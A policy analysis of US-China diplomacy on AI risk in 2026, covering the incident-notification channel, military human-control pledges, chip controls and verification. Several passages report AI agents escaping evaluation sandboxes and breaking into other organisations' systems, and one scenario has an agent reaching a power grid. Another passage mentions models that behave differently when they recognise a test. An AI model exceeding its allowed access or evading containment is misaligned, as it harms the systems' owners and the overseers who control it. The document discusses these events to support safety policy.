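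The mismatch is probably harmless while both sides know the two terms refer to the same technology. It could matter in an urgent message, because a Chinese duty officer who was warned of an "SI incident" might think the Americans had built the superintelligence that researchers worry about.

The small difference in dates matters in practice because "in November" implies a session that month, while "by November" sets a deadline. Yonhap took the American phrase to refer to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, instead describes a dialogue specifically about AI, scheduled for November.

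China's foreign ministry also announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The memorandum is not specific to AI, but a fast line between commanders would help if an autonomous drone or a faulty warning system caused a confrontation. The ministry's one-page summary gave few details. ABC News reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the working-level contacts were worthwhile. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw them as an effort to make the relationship's stability outlast the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

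The governments also differ over what the dialogue is for. On 28 September a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo replied that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the UN to be the main channel for global rules, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S.* (2026). The Trump administration rejects that role for the UN.

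Chinese state media have also connected the dialogue to trade. China Economic Net's 1 October commentary *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) suggests that the two countries should use the dialogue to discuss limits on applications, control of AI systems, malicious use and how to handle sudden dangers. It also argues that technology and trade barriers raise the cost of innovation and leave less room to cooperate. Greer had kept chip controls out of the New York talks, but Beijing still raises them.

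### What remains undefined in the incident channel

The incident channel is the most practical result of 2026. It could become a working mechanism, but the two governments have published only a sentence each about it. Several basic points are open:

- **What counts as an incident.** The American proposal covered events that threaten national security, but the September summaries refer simply to incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into an American company's platform in 2026. Neither government has explained whether it would expect a call about something like that, or only about an attack on the other country.
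- **Who makes the call and who answers it.** Neither government has named an office. On the Chinese side, the trade negotiators, the foreign ministry, the internet regulator and the armed forces could each claim the job.
- **Whether a government has to call, and how soon.** Agreeing to establish a channel is not the same as promising to use it.
- **What the caller has to disclose.** A warning that leaves out how an AI system got into a network may be useless, but a full account could teach the other side how to do it.
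- **How a government would find out.** An incident usually happens at a company first. The US government's reviews of new models are voluntary, as Bessent told Axios, and the two summaries do not mention any duty on companies to report.

Bessent's later remarks add to the uncertainty. On 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that Bessent "plans to propose" a notification process and thought Beijing would agree, although the two governments had announced their agreement on a channel a week earlier. He may have given the interview before the summit, or meant that the two sides still had to work out the procedure. On 10 November he again said that they had agreed to establish the channel, and neither government has announced that it is operating.

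The Axios interview suggests why Beijing might want such a channel. Bessent said the New York talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents, as well as cyber and biological attacks by non-state groups. He thought Chinese officials had not realised how powerful their own open models were until Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. This is an American negotiator's account of Chinese thinking, so it calls for some caution. But the incident he described would have given Beijing a reason, apart from American pressure, to worry about AI agents.

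### Shenzhen and military decisions

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech in New York on 10 November, before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare how they evaluate and test advanced models before release. Such comparisons would go well beyond reporting incidents, since they could help each government find dangers before an accident. Trump was less enthusiastic, having said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

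Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation that held the technology back. Because the two leaders did not define the phrase, it commits neither government to any particular safeguard.

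The next day, Bessent made a more specific claim, telling CNBC the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

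The first version would require a person to take part each time an AI system chose a target, while the second would let a commander approve an attack and leave a swarm of drones to choose hundreds of targets on its own. Neither version defines "major" or "involved". An officer with ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is involved, but may have no real chance to disagree.

China's official account does not confirm either version. Xinhua presents Xi's call to keep AI under human control as his own view and does not mention military decisions. The only specific agreement it records is to draw up an "action plan" for relations in general. Xi's remark about human control states a general principle, and reading it as covering weapons would be an interpretation.

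Xi may well have agreed with Trump in private. The principle is close to what both armed forces already accept, and Bessent had little reason to invent it. But the Lima agreement is better evidence of a shared commitment, because Beijing published it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work. *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (Scripps News, 2026) reports a separate three-way summit that produced agreements on energy and nuclear risks. Bessent attributed the understanding on military AI to Trump and Xi alone, so Russia does not appear to be part of it.

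### The dialogue planned for November

It is unclear whether the November session of the AI dialogue took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance it. Neither Xinhua's account of that meeting nor the Reuters report of Bessent's remarks afterwards mentions a separate session, and there was no public sign of one by 6 December.

The White House met its deadline if the "next exchange" was the conversation between Trump and Xi, as Yonhap had expected. But the two presidents also had trade, Taiwan and the Strait of Hormuz to discuss, and they are unlikely to have compared methods of testing AI models. That work needs engineers and officials with time to go through the details. If they did not hold a session of their own, the dialogue has so far consisted of part of one round of trade talks in New York and part of one summit.

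Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They still have to settle the tariff cuts they discussed in September and decide what happens to the trade truce, which expires in January.

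## Does intense competition prevent cooperation on AI risk?

The United States and China have reached all of their understandings about AI while the United States was restricting China's access to chips. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons shows that such rivals can agree on at least something about the dangers of AI.

The more plausible view is that competition keeps agreements on AI risk shallow and fragile, and few people claim that it prevents them entirely. Agreements are shallow because neither government will accept a limit that might put it behind, and fragile because either may abandon them in the next dispute. The evidence for this is indirect, since no one can observe what the two governments would have agreed to if they had not been competing. It comes from the timing of controls and talks, what happened to US-China talks on other dangers, and the Cold War.

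### How rivalry could block agreement or encourage it

Competition could get in the way in at least four ways:

- **Distrust.** Each government may suspect that the other wants talks mainly to gather information. Chow quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She argued in July 2026 that without talks the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. Chinese officials who read such remarks have good reason to send negotiators who know little.
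- **Linkage.** A government may withhold its help on a shared danger to win a concession on something else, or to punish the other side for an unrelated act.
- **Domestic politics.** A president who limited American AI companies in return for a Chinese promise would have to defend the deal in Congress, where members of both parties want tighter controls on China.
- **Secrecy.** A useful warning about a dangerous model may help the other side build one like it.

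Competition can also give rivals a reason to cooperate, because developers in a hurry have more accidents. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists several from the summer of 2026, including the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations in July. Google's Gemini and Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 also acted outside the intended scope of their safety evaluations. Since the incidents involved models from both countries, neither government can treat the problem as only the other's.

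Hostile governments also need to be able to predict each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) counts this among the main reasons rivals cooperate on strategic technology, since uncertainty can lead to an escalation that neither wants. A channel for explaining that a cyberattack was an accident could prevent retaliation between hostile governments, while friendly ones hardly need one. Poor relations therefore make an incident channel more valuable, even as they make joint research less likely.

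### Controls and talks side by side

If chip controls drove Beijing away from talks, one would expect it to cancel or postpone meetings after new American measures. The dates don't show that pattern:

| Tighter US measure | Nearest talks | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: first broad controls on AI chips | 14 November 2022: Biden and Xi agree in Bali to resume climate talks | Talks 38 days later |
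| 17 October 2023: stricter chip limits | 1 November: both countries sign the Bletchley Declaration; 15 November: Woodside summit | Talks 15 and 29 days later |
| 14 May 2024: higher tariffs on Chinese chips and electric cars | 14 May 2024: AI talks in Geneva | Same day |
| 2 December 2024: controls on high-bandwidth memory | 16 November 2024: Lima statement on nuclear weapons | Talks 16 days earlier |
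| 29 September 2025: Entity List extended to subsidiaries | 30 October 2025: Busan summit, with no result on AI | Talks 31 days later |
| October 2026: proposed curbs on American investment | 24 September and 19 November 2026: Washington and Shenzhen summits | Between the two |
| 16 November 2026: remote-access rule | 19 November 2026: Shenzhen summit | Talks 3 days later |

Beijing objected to the October 2023 limits but took part in both meetings that followed. The limits took effect two days after the Woodside summit.

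Beijing reacted most strongly in October 2025, when it imposed new controls on rare earths after the US Entity List change. Trump and Xi used their meeting in Busan to repair the damage, and AI risk hardly came up. In that case competition did crowd out the subject, though it did not stop the leaders from meeting.

In the autumn of 2026, Washington tightened its rules in the middle of a series of summits. The Treasury proposed a rule to restrict American high-tech investment in China (ABC News, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, 2026). BIS then issued its remote-access rule on the day Trump left for Asia (Associated Press). Xi still greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

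Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the AI dialogue with China, and by BIS's account his department also helped write the remote-access rule. Bessent was well placed to ask for a delay if he thought the rule would wreck the summit, so he probably expected Beijing to tolerate it. But his double role makes it harder to keep AI safety separate from chip controls. His department helped decide which chips Chinese companies can rent, so Chinese officials who meet him to discuss AI safety will very likely raise both subjects.

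These few cases can't show that controls do no harm. Both governments wanted to preserve their trade truce in 2026, Beijing for lower tariffs and Washington for rare earths. The truce could explain both why they held talks and why Beijing let the remote-access rule pass. The agreements were so limited that Beijing had little to withhold in protest. And Washington has tightened its controls so often that almost any meeting would fall within a few weeks of a new measure.

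Cooperation may soon face a harder test, because Congress may ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in its annual defence bill and the truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If the truce lapsed and the two governments still put the incident channel into operation, that would be much better evidence that they can keep safety separate from competition.

The evidence on whether easing export controls helps cooperation is no clearer. Washington allowed H20 chip sales to China again in July 2025, but Beijing discouraged them, and the Busan summit three months later produced nothing on AI. Washington relaxed its policy on the H200 in January 2026, and in May China announced a new AI dialogue. But alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model, released in April, might have restarted the talks even without the policy change.

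### Talks that China called off

Talks on other shared dangers offer better support for the claim. On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China announced eight countermeasures. It cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended climate talks, along with cooperation in areas such as criminal cases and the return of illegal migrants, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). The Diplomat's *China Suspends Military Dialogues, Climate Change Talks With US* (2022) observed that the measures struck at the Biden administration's priorities.

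The cancelled military talks included meetings held since 1998 under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, where officers from the two countries discussed how their ships and aircraft could avoid dangerous encounters. China called off these meetings while its forces were holding unprecedented drills around Taiwan, when a collision was more likely than usual. They did not resume until April 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister also declined a call from his American counterpart.

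This is a bad precedent for the AI incident channel. American officials tend to think a hotline matters most in a crisis. Chinese leaders have sometimes treated contact as a sign of good relations, to be withdrawn when relations are bad. A channel that works only in calm periods could still help with a runaway AI agent during one, but not during a confrontation over Taiwan.

However, Beijing suspended the climate talks in 2022 over Taiwan rather than technology. They were still suspended when BIS issued its first broad chip controls that October, yet Xi agreed to resume them five weeks later. Beijing has answered chip controls mainly with export controls of its own, such as limits on gallium and rare earths, and there is no public case of it ending risk talks because of chip controls. One possible exception is the second round of the Geneva talks, which never took place, though neither government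 has publicly blamed chips.

Nuclear talks followed a similar course. American and Chinese officials met to discuss arms control on 6 November 2023. On 17 July 2024, the Chinese foreign ministry said it was putting off another round because the United States had continued to sell arms to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang 2024) lists four arms packages that Washington had announced since the meeting, ranging from military electronics to attack drones and worth a total of just over $1 billion. The State Department replied that linking the two issues "undermines strategic stability".

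Taiwan may not have been the only reason China suspended the talks. *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (Kulacki 2024) points to disappointing results from earlier official and unofficial talks between the two countries' arms control experts. China had also long insisted that the United States and Russia, with their much larger arsenals, make deep cuts before it would negotiate. If Beijing expected little from the talks, the arms sales gave it a convenient occasion to stop. It still engaged on at least one nuclear subject four months later, when Xi joined Biden in the Lima statement.

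Some cooperation has faded without any such event. The two countries opened a centre near Beijing in 2016 to train people in protecting nuclear material from theft, a subject on which their interests hardly conflict. NTI, an American group that works on nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition "has derailed official engagement" there. Experts have met at the centre unofficially several times since 2018, including in July 2026. Thorpe, writing for NTI, warns that a diplomatic event on any topic can become a "battlefield of strategic competition". NTI helps organise the unofficial talks, so it has an interest in stressing the need for them. Still, its account is closer than the Taiwan cases to what pessimists about AI cooperation expect, because the rivalry gradually damaged cooperation on a subject where both sides gain.

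Like China, the United States has suspended talks on shared dangers. It broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

By 2026 nuclear talks were reviving despite the technology rivalry. American and Chinese officials met quietly that year to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, and Xi did not repeat the demand that the other two cut their arsenals first. But Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals.

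The suspended talks suggest that disputes over Taiwan threaten diplomacy on AI risk more than disputes over chips do. At their meeting in Shenzhen, Xi asked Trump for more coordination on AI safety and told him to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions, according to Xinhua. A large arms sale to Taiwan in 2027 could put the AI dialogue at risk even if Washington did not change its chip rules.

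### The Cold War precedent

The United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc for more than forty years. During that time, the United States and the Soviet Union also reached many agreements to reduce the danger of war. CoCom, a committee that began work in 1950, coordinated the restrictions. Its members kept common lists of goods, including advanced computers and machine tools, that they would not sell to communist countries without permission.

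The first was the hotline. In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. The two governments agreed to set up a direct link the following June. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. An AI incident channel would similarly let one government explain an alarming event before the other misread it.

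The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet ships had been harassing each other, and some had collided. The two navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, to signal their intentions, and to meet every year to review complaints. In the same week, Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first limits on their long-range missiles and on defences against them. Brezhnev went ahead with the summit even though Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours two weeks earlier, while Soviet ships were supplying the country. Xi similarly received Trump three days after the remote-access rule.

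Anger about illicit technology sales did not stop agreements either. In 1987 Americans learned that a subsidiary of Toshiba had secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. The Senate voted in June to ban Toshiba's imports. In December Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles.

Crises in the rivalry did halt other agreements and talks about arms limits, but simple ways to communicate survived. Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay a vote on a second missile treaty after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Soviet negotiators walked out of talks in 1983 when new American missiles arrived in Europe. The hotline stayed open throughout, and in July 1984, with the arms talks still suspended, the two governments agreed to add a fax link to it.

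That is encouraging for the AI incident channel, but the two situations differ in important ways. The Soviet Union kept up accident prevention when relations were poor, whereas China cancelled its maritime talks with the United States in 2022. The Soviet leadership had also come close to nuclear war in 1962, and no AI incident has yet frightened the United States and China as much.

Another change since the Cold War is that export controls now target the technology under discussion. CoCom restricted computers and machine tools while the treaties limited missiles, but American chip controls restrict the main ingredient of AI. If Washington proposed a joint limit on training compute, Beijing would see a country with seven times as much compute asking it to accept that disadvantage.

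The Soviet Union faced an offer like this in 1946. Under the American Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled atomic energy, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. The Soviets rejected the plan as an unfair attempt to preserve American dominance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a study that contrasts the plan with the relatively successful Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty was also unequal, since it let five countries keep nuclear weapons and barred the rest from getting them, but the rest received access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. An unequal agreement on AI might also work if the weaker side gained something from it.

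### What the United States shared with the Soviet Union

The United States has also helped a rival make its weapons safer. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The Soviet weapons were aimed at Americans, but the United States was still safer if no rogue officer could fire one.

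In a 2024 study, Jeffrey Ding examined this case and others in which the United States considered sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, he found that the outcome depended heavily on how complicated the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. A government can share a simple idea with little contact, but for more complex systems engineers have to work together, and each side risks exposing sensitive information about its weapons.

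Earlier contact helps build that trust. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) attributes the success with the Soviet Union partly to previous exchanges between experts. With China and Pakistan, the lack of such exchanges hindered sharing even though circumstances otherwise favoured it. RAND concludes that the United States may need to talk to Chinese AI specialists now if it wants the option of closer cooperation later.

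Unlike a nuclear lock, which doesn't make a warhead more powerful, many AI safety methods can also make a model more useful. RAND gives the example of research into how models work internally, which has occasionally led to more efficient designs. Such designs would help Chinese developers who are short of chips. AI safety also changes quickly and depends on skills that researchers learn by working together, so according to Ding, much of it would be hard to share without a high degree of trust.

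Safer technology can also encourage riskier behaviour. American officials decided against sharing the locks with Pakistan partly because they feared Pakistan would then keep its weapons closer to readiness. The same could happen with military AI. Sullivan argued in 2024 that American soldiers would adopt AI faster once they trusted it, and Chinese soldiers presumably would too. A somewhat safer system that was used in a missile warning centre might be more dangerous than an unreliable one that nobody used.

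### Should safety talks depend on chip policy?

Bessent wants the US to talk to China while competing with it. In a November speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences but still had to manage shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. In an interview after Shenzhen, he said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". He also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reports.

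This is close to what Sullivan and Campbell recommended in 2019, and Chu and other former officials now make a similar case. If a warning from Beijing would help stop an attack on American banks, the United States gains even if China does too. Neither side should need chips or tariff cuts in return. The Cold War hotline and the series of meetings since 2023 are good evidence for this view.

The approach has worked so far on measures that required little of either government. Safeguards that might slow the leading American companies are harder to agree on, as Trump made clear in September. At the White House, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He had also written on social media, "WHOEVER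 WINS AI, WINS!" Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he again warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

These remarks are the most direct evidence that competition limits cooperation, because the president gave the rivalry as his reason. He can hardly ask Xi to accept a limit on Chinese developers that he refuses to put on American ones. But his administration also disliked AI regulation for other reasons, such as its cost to business. It has also set up a nominally voluntary review of new models before release, which the German Marshall Fund describes as strident. Trump may therefore object less to checks on AI than to rules that would bind him.

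Chinese commentators argue that Washington should ease its controls if it wants real cooperation. Their case is strongest for agreements that would require Beijing to open its laboratories or limit its developers, because it would be odd for China to do either for a government whose stated aim is to keep it as far behind as possible. Relaxing the controls might also strengthen Chinese officials who favour working with the United States.

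The difficulty with trading chips for talks is that China could suspend the talks a year later, as it did with the nuclear talks in 2024, and keep the chips. The H20 episode also suggests that Beijing may not value the concession highly. Linkage has worked better when both sides could see what they were getting. In November 2025 Washington suspended its Entity List change and China suspended its newest rare-earth controls, and manufacturers could soon tell whether the minerals were arriving. A promise to test AI models more carefully would be much harder to check.

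George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that the two governments might start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, and use the results to build confidence. That would help the general relationship, but it is less clear that Chinese soybean purchases would make either army or any AI company more willing to discuss its systems.

Others would secure the American lead first and negotiate afterwards. The National Security Commission on AI wanted to cooperate "from a position of strength", and Amodei's plan leaves agreement with authoritarian governments until last. A country that is ahead can offer the other side more and has more room to be careful. China joined the 2026 talks while its models were still behind, so an American lead doesn't by itself keep Beijing away.

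But nobody has defined how large a lead would be enough, so officials who want "as large of a lead as possible" can always find a reason to keep waiting. In the Cold War, waiting for superiority did not produce limits on missiles. The United States had far more intercontinental missiles than the Soviet Union in the mid-1960s, but Soviet leaders began formal talks on limits only in 1969, when they had nearly caught up. If China's leaders reason the same way, they may accept a hotline while they are behind but no limit on AI development until they catch up. Waiting also loses years in which experts could have got to know each other, and RAND's history of the nuclear locks suggests that those relationships are valuable.

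The most sceptical Americans think Beijing uses safety talks to gather information or weaken the chip controls. China's complaints in Geneva and its use of the nuclear talks as leverage both support this suspicion. Beijing could also simply want the talks to last, expecting that American officials will hesitate to disrupt them. McGuire would keep any talks narrow and maintain full pressure on chips while they continue.

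That danger is real, although it is within Washington's control. American officials suspended a control as part of the truce in November 2025. But a year later they issued the remote-access rule three days before a summit, so talks do not always hold them back. Bad Chinese motives also matter less for some kinds of cooperation than for others. If Beijing warned Washington of a runaway AI agent only to improve its image, the warning would be just as useful. But if Beijing promised to limit the training of its most powerful models and didn't mean it, the United States could lose ground by keeping its side of the agreement.

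## What could the two rivals share or verify safely?

Because neither government can count on the other's good faith, any cooperation should lower a risk that both countries face without helping the rival in some other way.

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues describe four ways in which joint work on AI safety could backfire:

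- It could make AI more capable everywhere, because some safety methods also improve performance. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, has done both.
- It could help the rival more than oneself and so narrow the gap.
- It could reveal secrets, including secrets about other things, such as weak points in a power grid.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in software that the two sides write together.

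The paper leaves the benefits of each kind of cooperation to later research, so a measure that avoids all four dangers could still be useless.

### Agreeing on words

A shared vocabulary is the easiest thing to agree on. Officials can define an "AI incident" from what both sides already know, without revealing anything new. They may still disagree about what belongs in the definition. Because *anquan* (safety or security) includes political security, Beijing might want to count what foreign chatbots say about the Party, and Washington would refuse. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that the main dispute is over who decides whether an event seriously threatens national security, and that Beijing does not want Washington to set that threshold alone.

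Bucknall and colleagues also warn that governments and companies use standards to favour their own industries. A short list of definitions for cross-border events would give them less to fight over than a full safety standard would.

### Incident notices

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create in September 2026 still needs a design. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Al-Sayed (2026) considers the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a model. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up these offices in 1987, and the American and Russian ones can exchange arms control messages at any hour. The messages are short and follow a set form, so a duty officer does not have to compose or interpret a diplomatic letter in an emergency.

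Al-Sayed points out that the nuclear centres report on what governments themselves do. A government knows when it has moved a missile, but AI systems belong to companies, and some recent break-ins became known only because the companies reported them.

The threshold for reporting an incident also matters. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics during a training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. A rule that covered only incidents that caused harm would exclude this one, but if governments had to report every unauthorised access, duty officers might receive so many notices that they missed an important one.

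Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would begin with "selective sharing", in which the two sides exchange limited information and discuss incidents that are already public (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). Discussing the Australian case together would show each government what the other considers unacceptable, without revealing anything new about OpenAI's model.

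### An AI agent in the power grid

Suppose a Chinese company is testing an agent that looks for software flaws. The agent gets out of its test environment, finds a stolen password and enters the control network of an Ohio electricity company, without causing a power outage.

A sensible trigger would be unauthorised access by an AI agent to any system on an agreed list, such as power, water, hospitals, banks and nuclear command, whether or not it had done damage. The country where the agent is running should send the notice. Nationality of the model would be a poor guide, because anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it in Texas. In this case the company tells a single Chinese office that is open day and night, and that office writes to its American counterpart:

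| Item | What the notice might contain |
|---|---|
| Times (UTC) | Agent entered at 02:10; company noticed at 05:40; notice sent at 06:30 |
| Target | Control network of a named electricity company in Ohio |
| Source | Internet addresses of the company's servers in Hangzhou |
| Status | Company stopped the agent at 05:55 but has not ruled out other copies |
| Cause | Believed accidental; no government body ordered it; inquiry continues |
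| Traces | The account the agent used and the files it left behind |
| Request | Confirm receipt and check whether the access has ended |
| Next update | 08:30 |

The notice leaves out the model's design and any working method of attack. If the agent used an unknown flaw in a common product, the Chinese office could name the product and tell its manufacturer how to fix the flaw.

The American office confirms receipt within minutes and alerts the electricity company. The company closes the account, blocks the addresses, saves its records and searches for other intruders. The office also tells military commanders what Beijing has said and that nobody has checked it yet. Later, the office reports whether the access has ended.

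The most dangerous period is before the notice arrives. If the electricity company spots the intruder at 03:00, American officials will have no explanation for three and a half hours. They would probably suspect an attack, because American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had hidden in American infrastructure so they could disrupt it in a crisis. An automated defence might then strike back at the servers in Hangzhou. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warns of this kind of escalation in *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post, and proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. The channel should therefore let the victim write first to ask whether the intruder belongs to the other country.

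A government could also abuse the channel. If its hackers were caught in the grid, it could blame a runaway agent. It could send a false alarm to make engineers disconnect healthy equipment, or use the reply to learn which intrusions the other side can detect. The receiver can limit these dangers by checking each notice against its own records and replying without explaining how it found the agent. A notice should not excuse the sender either, and claims of accident would soon stop being believable if several incidents occurred in places of military value.

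With those precautions, the notice gives away little about either country's AI and could prevent a retaliation that both would regret. But the notice depends on the company telling its government promptly, and an agent can do a lot of damage in the hours before anyone detects it.

### Testing methods

Bucknall and colleagues consider model evaluations a harder area for cooperation than common protocols, because some tests reveal how to get dangerous work out of a model. Developers once found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers. If a tester found a similar trick for designing viruses, it would be useful to a weapons programme. Even without the trick, a detailed test of how well a model designs viruses would help someone building a model for that purpose measure their progress.

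Other parts of testing are safer to discuss. In the China Daily report, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggests exchanges on measuring the risk of losing control and on testing models that behave differently once they recognise a test. He also mentions the design of sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain a model during testing. A better sandbox does not make the model more capable, and it would address a problem from 2026, when both American and Chinese models went beyond the limits of their evaluations.

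Each side could publish its general method for testing models and keep its questions private. This would protect secrets and keep the test useful, since a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass them. But neither government could fully check the other's results. Comparing how they test models, as Bessent expects them to do, is about as far as the governments could go without running tests together.

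### Keeping weights from criminals

If criminals stole the weights of a frontier model, they could remove its safeguards and use it against either country. Bucknall and colleagues suggest common standards for storing weights, including standards for the security hardware that holds encryption keys. They also suggest ways for an outsider to confirm, without seeing the weights, that a company has protected them. Rival countries already use common encryption standards while keeping their own systems secret.

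Cooperating on security is difficult because defences that keep out criminals also hinder spies, and each government may want access to the other's laboratories while keeping its own secure. The United States also has more to protect, because its companies have the strongest closed models, while many leading Chinese developers publish their weights. MiniMax's decision to hold back some of M4's abilities suggests that Chinese developers are starting to become less open. The two countries could safely share general security standards, but a joint inspection of a real laboratory's defences would be unsafe because it would show the visitors where to break in.

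### Human control of weapons

The two countries can promise to keep people in control of weapons without revealing any technology. In proposals published in September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang proposed similar red lines, with protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the term for different degrees of machine autonomy.

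That definition does not exist yet. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang calls for more research on what the phrase means in practice. When SIPRI (2026), a Swedish peace research institute, compared how China, India and the United States might apply human control in their nuclear systems, it relied heavily on technical, media and industry reports because official positions were unclear.

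A case from the spring of 2026 shows why a person's approval isn't enough. According to a CNN report that Huxiu recounts, an American military intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Biddle (2026) complains in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the technology industry prefers to worry about imaginary disasters.

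If the account is right, people made every decision and nearly made a terrible one. A useful definition would require the person in charge to have the original evidence, enough time to examine it and the authority to stop the operation. The two militaries could compare such rules without exposing much. Verifying compliance would be harder, because an inspector would need to see the software in a weapon or command centre, and its owner could change that software the next day.

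### Checking a limit on training

A limit on training would address the most dangerous AI systems before anyone builds them, but it is the hardest measure to make safe. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told a Brookings audience that arms control was the wrong framework for now. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data needed to negotiate arms control.

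Suppose they nevertheless agreed that neither would use more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train a model. Frontier developers have passed that figure, so a real limit would probably be higher, but it is convenient for an example. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> calculations in 90 days. To reach the limit in that time, a developer would need about 32,500 of them. Four methods could help to catch a violation:

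| Method | What it could confirm | What it would miss | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Roughly how much compute a country has | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is doing | Rough outside estimates exist, but no shared register |
| Data-centre inspection | That a declared site holds the declared chips | Hidden sites, and work between visits | Arms inspectors know the basic method, but no agreement gives them access |
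| Power use | That a large site exists, and its approximate size | Small sites, and what the power is for | Satellites can already find large sites |
| Records built into hardware | How much training a chip has done | Chips without the feature, or with altered records | Some components exist, but no trusted complete system |

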